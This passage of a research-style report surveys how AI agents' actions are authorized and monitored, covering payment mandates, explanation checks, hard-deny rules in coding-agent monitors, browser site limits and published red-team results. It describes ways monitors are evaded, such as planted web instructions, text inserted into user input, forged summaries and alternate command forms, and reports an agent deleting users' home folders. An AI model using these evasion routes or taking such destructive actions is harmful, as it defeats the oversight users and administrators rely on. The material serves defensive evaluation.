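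Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyzed the newer version of AP2, which added purchases without the user present and defenses against the reuse of old mandates. They identified 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one system configuration. They demonstrated attacks for all eight on their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. They also concluded that a validly signed purchase may not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

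Mandates are still useful in a dispute because they record what the user approved. If the agent bought $110 shoes under a $120 limit, the user can't plausibly deny having authorized that price. If it paid $150, the merchant or payment company should have refused. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and a related system called Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says AP2 defines what the user has authorized and Verifiable Intent provides the evidence. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

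### Asking the user again

When the user is present, AP2 has her approve the finished cart instead of a set of limits. She does this on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, because an agent may describe its own purchase wrongly. She sees the actual item, seller and price, and her approval applies only to that cart.

Fresh confirmation can also stop the thief in the stolen session if approval requires a key on the owner's device. If the thief can approve by clicking a button in the same session, the confirmation adds no evidence that the owner approved the action.

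Confirmation works less well when the user is honest but mistaken. If she asks the agent to pay the account in a forged notice, the confirmation screen will show that account, and she will probably approve it because it matches the notice. She may also approve without reading, as many people do with ordinary permission prompts. Confirmation helps most when the screen shows something she can check from her own knowledge, such as a price far above what she expected to pay.

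### Checking who the user is

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives verified security researchers more permissive models. Its premise is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI later added further levels for customers who provide more evidence that they are legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

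Individual applicants must show government identification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 1, 2026, they must also log in with a passkey held on a physical device, or lose their extra access. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password, and requiring one makes it harder for a thief to take over a trusted account. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* lets organizations instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, so OpenAI relies partly on their word.

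These checks can verify who is making a request, which a typed claim such as "I'm a security tester" can't. They should particularly help people like the students in the defense competition. In terms of the earlier odds calculation, an identity check raises the odds that a request is honest before anyone reads it.

But a verified person can still lie about their purpose. A real security researcher can ask for help testing a client's system and then use the answer against a company that never agreed to a test. Similarly, an identity check could confirm where a biologist works but not what she plans to do with a method.

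Verifying identity makes later punishment possible. If a researcher misuses an account, the company can close it and tell the police whose it was. That prospect deters people with a reputation to lose more than it deters people who have stolen or bought someone else's identity.

### Checking the agent's reasons against records

Anthropic's classifier never reads the agent's explanations. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose using explanations in a way that can't make a decision more permissive. The agent fills in a form giving the purpose of the action, the tool, the target, any limits, the policy that permits it, and any untrusted material it relied on. A server then compares the entries with its own records of the user's request, the current policy and the material the agent has read.

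The server allows the action if everything matches, sends it for review if something is uncertain or missing, and denies it if an important entry contradicts the records. It combines this verdict with those of the ordinary permission check and any controls on the action's effects:

final decision = strictest of (permission check, explanation check, effect controls)

An explanation can therefore turn "allow" into "review" or "deny", but never the reverse. For amounts, the server requires

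proposed amount ≤ amount in the explanation ≤ amount the request allows

Suppose a user's request allows a refund of up to $100. The agent says it will refund at most $80 but then proposes $90. The refund is within the user's limit, but the server denies it because the agent's explanation doesn't match its action. This check could catch an honest mistake or an agent confused by a planted instruction.

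The design resembles the hospital software that looks for an appointment to explain why someone accessed a record, except that here the agent proposes the explanation and the server only checks it.

Zhu and Wang tested the server on 136 scenarios. It gave the specified verdict in every one and allowed none of the 96 with a serious contradiction. A version that accepted any nonempty explanation allowed 60 of those 96. But they wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so the perfect score shows only that the server follows its rules and doesn't measure how often it would err in real use. In a second test, the server forwarded none of 48 contradictory requests, but the software only created drafts and never carried out an action.

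The form may be difficult for agents to complete. In a small pilot with four models, the result matched the specified verdict in 71 of 96 first attempts and in 66 of 96 after feedback from the server. Sending mismatched explanations back for correction would therefore not reliably fix them, and some legitimate work would probably have to wait for a person.

Under the design, even after that person approves the action, the server must load the current records and check everything again before the action runs, since the user may have canceled the request or an administrator may have changed the policy. Zhu and Wang haven't tested this step.

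A request can be dishonest even if the server records it accurately. If a thief uses a stolen session to ask for a refund, the server may record the request as the user's, and a truthful explanation from the agent will match that record.

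## Combining fixed rules with the task

A fixed rule against payments to new accounts would still stop this thief, because the rule doesn't depend on what he asked for. It would also block some honest customers' payments. The monitors in Claude Code, Codex and Chrome therefore judge actions against both fixed rules and the task. They differ mainly in what happens when a rule forbids something the user has requested.

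### Three orders of precedence

Suppose a team's fixed rules forbid force pushes and forbid sending secrets, such as access keys, to outside services. The simplest way to add the user's request is to let it narrow what the rules permit and do nothing else:

```
if a fixed rule forbids the action:      block
if the action doesn't serve the task:    block
otherwise:                               allow
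```

A more permissive monitor also lets a specific request lift a prohibition:

```
if the user specifically asked for it:   allow
if a fixed rule forbids the action:      block
if the action doesn't serve the task:    block
otherwise:                               allow
```

A compromise keeps a few prohibitions that no request or approval in the session can lift, known as hard denies:

```
if a hard deny covers the action:        block
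otherwise:                               continue as in the permissive version
```

Here the team has made the rule about secrets a hard deny and left the rule about force pushes as an ordinary one.

| Action | Request can only narrow | Request can lift any rule | Hard denies stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force push the user asked for | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Force push nobody asked for | Block | Block | Block |
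| Upload of secrets the user asked for | Block | Allow | Block |

To see what an attacker could gain, let F be the actions the fixed rules permit, T the actions that serve the task, E the actions the user specifically asked for, and H the actions under a hard deny. The monitors allow these sets:

request can only narrow: F ∩ T

request can lift any rule: (F ∩ T) ∪ E

hard denies stay: [(F ∩ T) ∪ E] \ H

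Someone who can write the request controls both T and E. If the request can only narrow what the fixed rules allow, that person can get the monitor to allow at most the actions in F. If the request can lift any rule, they can get it to allow any action. If some rules are hard denies, which the request can't lift, they can get it to allow any action outside H.

The third formula includes the other two as special cases. If H contains everything the fixed rules forbid, a request can't lift any of them, and if H is empty, a request can lift them all. By the earlier break-even rule, an action belongs in H if a miss would do more harm than refusing the honest requests for it. A hard deny also does less harm when an honest user can easily do the job by hand.

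The team could get the same three verdicts by deleting the strictest monitor's rule against force pushes and relying on its task-relative check. But a rule that a request can lift also sets how specific that request must be. A simple relevance test might accept a request to clean up the repository as a reason for a force push, whereas Claude Code requires the user to name the push and the branch.

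The order also has to cover cases where a check fails to give an answer. *Metis* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, writes its precedence as a formula. In simplified form, the first line that applies decides:

```
verdict(call) =
    planning verdict         if the agent may only plan
    protected-item verdict   if a check on protected paths or secrets applies
    rule verdict             if a stored rule matches
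    scope verdict            if the call reaches outside the permitted folders
    mode default             otherwise
```

Because the planning check comes first, an old allow rule can't authorize a change while the agent is only supposed to plan. The hard checks still apply in bypass mode, where the user has switched off ordinary approval. But if Metis's classifier fails in that mode, the call goes through. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's reviewer instead block an action when the review produces no usable verdict.

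### Hard denies in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, in March 2026 auto mode's classifier first checked an action against its block rules, then looked for an exception, and finally considered what the user had authorized. An explicit request could clear a block. By August, Anthropic had added hard denies. The only built-in one covers data exfiltration (sending code or secrets somewhere external).

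The classifier is itself only one step. Leaving out rules that force a question to the user and some special cases, the current order is:

```
1. a coded deny rule matches                     block
2. a coded allow rule matches                    allow
3. the action only reads, or edits the project   allow
4. the classifier reviews everything else:
     a hard deny applies                         block
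     an ordinary block applies, with no
       exception and no explicit request         block
     otherwise                                   allow
```

The ordinary block stops a force push unless the user specifically asked for one. The hard deny stops the agent from posting access keys on a public text-sharing site even if the user asks it to. To post them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

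A hard deny overrides any argument in the conversation, but a model can still apply it wrongly because the rule is written in ordinary English and the classifier has to recognize that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to write a coded deny rule. According to Anthropic's page on permission rules, the software enforces these rules itself, so nothing in a prompt or CLAUDE.md can change them. Coded rules match commands as written, so they can miss the same operation in another form, a weakness that Chen and Lin measured. A classifier may recognize the other form, so the two protections partly compensate for each other's weaknesses.

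Coded allow rules can weaken the hard deny because they apply before it. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate, and the classifier never reviews that call. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the allow list.

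What counts as "exfiltration" also depends on context, mostly from outside the conversation. By default, Anthropic lets the agent send credentials to the service they belong to, and treats destinations outside the working folder and its configured repositories as external. Users and administrators can add trusted domains and storage locations in their settings, so the same upload can be routine at one company and forbidden at another.

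Claude Code can draft these settings from the project's README, configuration files and recent commands. The user must accept or reject the draft as a whole, though she can edit it afterwards. Someone who can edit the project might get an untrusted address into the draft, so the user should check it before accepting.

Organizations also have to choose the right kind of rule. A developer's exception can override an organization's ordinary block, but not its hard deny. A hard deny applies only in auto mode, though, so a thief at the user's keyboard could avoid it by switching to another mode. A coded deny rule in settings that the organization controls would still block the thief's command in that mode, if the rule matched it.

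### Risk and authorization in Codex

If the user turns on Auto-review, a separate model judges Codex's requests to leave its sandbox. It rates how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorized it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the rule for combining the ratings:

| Risk | Enough user authorization | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allow, if policy permits | Allow, if policy permits |
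| High | Allow, unless a deny rule matches | Deny |
| Critical | Deny | Deny |

A requested force push would probably be rated high risk but allowed, while an unrequested one would not be allowed. The outcome for the requested upload of secrets is harder to predict, because the user's request can justify an action the reviewer rates high risk but not one it rates critical. The critical rating therefore works like a hard deny, except that a model decides each time which actions it covers.

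The first row of the table explains why, in Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's monitor allowed some actions that it had rated as poorly authorized.

A user who disagrees with a denial can select that action and approve it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer considers the approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Companies can write part of the policy, and their version takes precedence over the user's.

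*prompt changes to guardian*, an early revision of the reviewer's instructions, shows how a change of wording can affect whether rules or requests take precedence. Under the earlier instructions, an explicit request for an exact action lowered the risk rating but couldn't outweigh clear signs of exfiltration or damage to the system. The revision told the reviewer to rate such an action low or medium risk, and said only that a *vague* statement of intent couldn't outweigh those signs. This moved Codex closer to letting a request override any rule. It also let permission change the estimate of danger, although a leaked key does just as much harm when the user asked for the leak.

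*Shall We Approve?* describes an approver that separately assesses the user's goal and scope, access to credentials, changes to security controls, immediate effects, and effects that a command sets up for later. A model still combines these assessments into one verdict, so separating them doesn't by itself guarantee that secrets won't leak.

Companies can also put limits outside the reviewer's control. OpenAI's setup, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), allows expected network destinations, blocks one public text-sharing site by name, and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. Administrators set these requirements, and users can't override them.

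These safeguards don't help when the user has switched them off. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. That action was wrong even if the user hadn't stated a limit. A fixed rule suits this case well, and Claude Code has one that stops any allow rule from approving the deletion of a home folder the software recognizes.

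The code editor Cursor has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that allow lists and a sandbox handle most actions, and a small model reviews the rest. The model is more lenient when the stakes are low and requires a clearer signal from the user when they are high. Gomes and McPeak describe no hard denies. The reviewer can open files in the workspace, so it can check what a script contains before the script runs.

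Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% for Codex in OpenAI's snapshot. These rates don't show which reviewer is stricter, because each reviews only the actions that its own sandbox and allow lists don't already handle. Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's reviewer on 6,122 labeled examples from internal use as well as synthetic cases, but they don't report a miss rate or false-block rate.

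### Site limits in Chrome

Chrome combines a critic, which checks each proposed action against the user's goal, with limits on which websites the agent can use. Parker calls these limits origin sets (an origin is roughly one website). A gating function decides which sites are relevant to each task. The full design has one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type.

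Suppose a user asks the agent to collect the ingredients for a recipe and put them in a grocery cart. The agent is allowed to read the recipe site and use the grocery site. If a planted comment on the recipe page leads the agent to the user's email, the browser blocks it from acting there unless the gating function classifies email as relevant to the task. The gating function doesn't read untrusted web content, so the comment can't influence it directly.

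The limit is therefore a derived policy. A model chooses the sites, at least when the agent tries to visit a new one, and the browser enforces the choice. The limit reduces the damage a misled agent can do, but it doesn't control the agent's actions on a relevant site, such as adding the wrong items to a cart. The first version was simpler than the full design because it tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

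Other limits don't depend on the task. Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites. It also asks before the agent signs in with a stored password, which the model never sees directly. A fixed check restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an agent could otherwise leak private information by putting it in an address.

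In Claude Code, a specific instruction at the start of a session can lift an ordinary block later. In Chrome, a user who says "buy the T-shirt" should still have to confirm the purchase when the agent reaches the payment page. Her original request limits what the agent may do but does not authorize sensitive steps such as payment. The confirmation protects her if a web page has influenced the purchase since her request, provided she notices. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a payment or message, so this confirmation is less certain than the one triggered by the list of sensitive sites.

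None of the three test actions is typical for a browser, but a bank transfer is similar to the force push. A transfer the user requested would pass the critic and then wait for the user to approve it. The critic should reject an unrequested transfer, and if the critic missed it, the user could still refuse.

### Who tested these monitors

The makers of these products ran or commissioned most of the published tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection, and hired a research vendor to compare auto mode with human approvers.

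| Test | Who ran it | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach, Codex | OpenAI | Honest, synthetic cases | 9.7% missed |
| Injection, Codex | OpenAI | Planted instructions, synthetic cases | 0.7% missed |
| Attacks on auto mode | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Real sessions with synthetic attacks added | 12% missed, then 7% |
| Injection, auto mode | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Planted instructions | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded per model |
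| Injection, Codex | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Planted instructions | 5.83% of attacks succeeded |
| Dangerous commands, auto mode | Vendor hired by Anthropic | Honest, one command swapped in | 11% missed |
| Unstated limits, three products | Yang and colleagues | Honest but incomplete requests | 54–93% missed |

OpenAI's figures come from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4. Trębacz and colleagues report recall of 90.3% for overreach and 99.3% for prompt injection. The injection figure covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Injection recall fell to 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

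In OpenAI's snapshot of real use, seven of 720 reviews ended in denial. This shows how rarely the reviewer blocks the agent, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, the reviewer approved 99.1%.

OpenAI's 90.3% recall and the 93% miss rate that Yang and colleagues found for Codex come from different kinds of cases. OpenAI's cases involved leaks, weakened security and irreversible operations, which look dangerous whatever limits the user sets. The reviewer also ran on a newer model by the time of the later study. A monitor that combines risk and authorization ratings will do worst when an action looks ordinary and the request doesn't state the user's limit, because neither rating then gives a reason to block.

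Apollo Research added synthetic attacks to recorded coding sessions, covering broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement came from verified facts about the setting rather than a more lenient or stricter reading of the task. Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks changed in the same test, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came with more of them.

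Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with the permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is about two attacks in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The monitor therefore had almost no attacks to stop, and the result is evidence of the models' own resistance more than of auto mode's effectiveness.

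The Codex results are more informative about the monitor. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in full access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, or about two-thirds less often. The test used the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August. Trajectory Labs also replaced both companies' browser integrations with a common one, which left out any safeguards built into the originals.

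In November, Yang and colleagues independently tested the three coding agents on banking and Slack tasks that contained planted instructions. The monitors wrongly blocked about 12% of authorized actions in Claude Code, 0.7% in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. Claude Code's rate is far above the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on ordinary software work. The classifier probably rates a payment or a message to an outsider as more dangerous than a typical software command, even when the user asked for it.

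The table has no separate figures for forged user requests or false claims of permission. A check by Sharma and colleagues suggests that auto mode gives the user's request a lot of weight. In their tests, they used the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the agent's operator, to tell the agent to propose particular calls. When they put the same instruction in the user's input instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but it means that anyone who can insert text into the user's input can get many otherwise blocked calls allowed.

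Fei and colleagues exploited the same weakness by planting forged summaries in Codex, an attack that worked until OpenAI's October update. Both vendors and outside researchers have found ways to mislead such reviewers into approving actions they should block.

### People as the alternative

The comparison with human approvers matters because a person is usually the fallback. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, the software changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

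The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The overlap between them is also informative:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a second reviewer usually catches more bad actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Here, requiring both reviewers to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

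The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The participants may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review code carefully are equally careful about an agent's actions. It also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some people may supervise by watching the work instead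 of reading each prompt, and the experiment would count them as inattentive.

The experiment also gives little evidence on whether a monitor needs to know the task. The commands were clearly dangerous, so a model applying fixed rules might have caught them too. The experiment included no harmless commands that looked dangerous. On those, a person who knew what she had asked for might have done better than the classifier.

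Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. The measure also excludes harm that the user explicitly requested, so it would miss an attacker who made a false request.

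Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may consider a rare question about a system they are responsible for more carefully than the testers considered one prompt among dozens.
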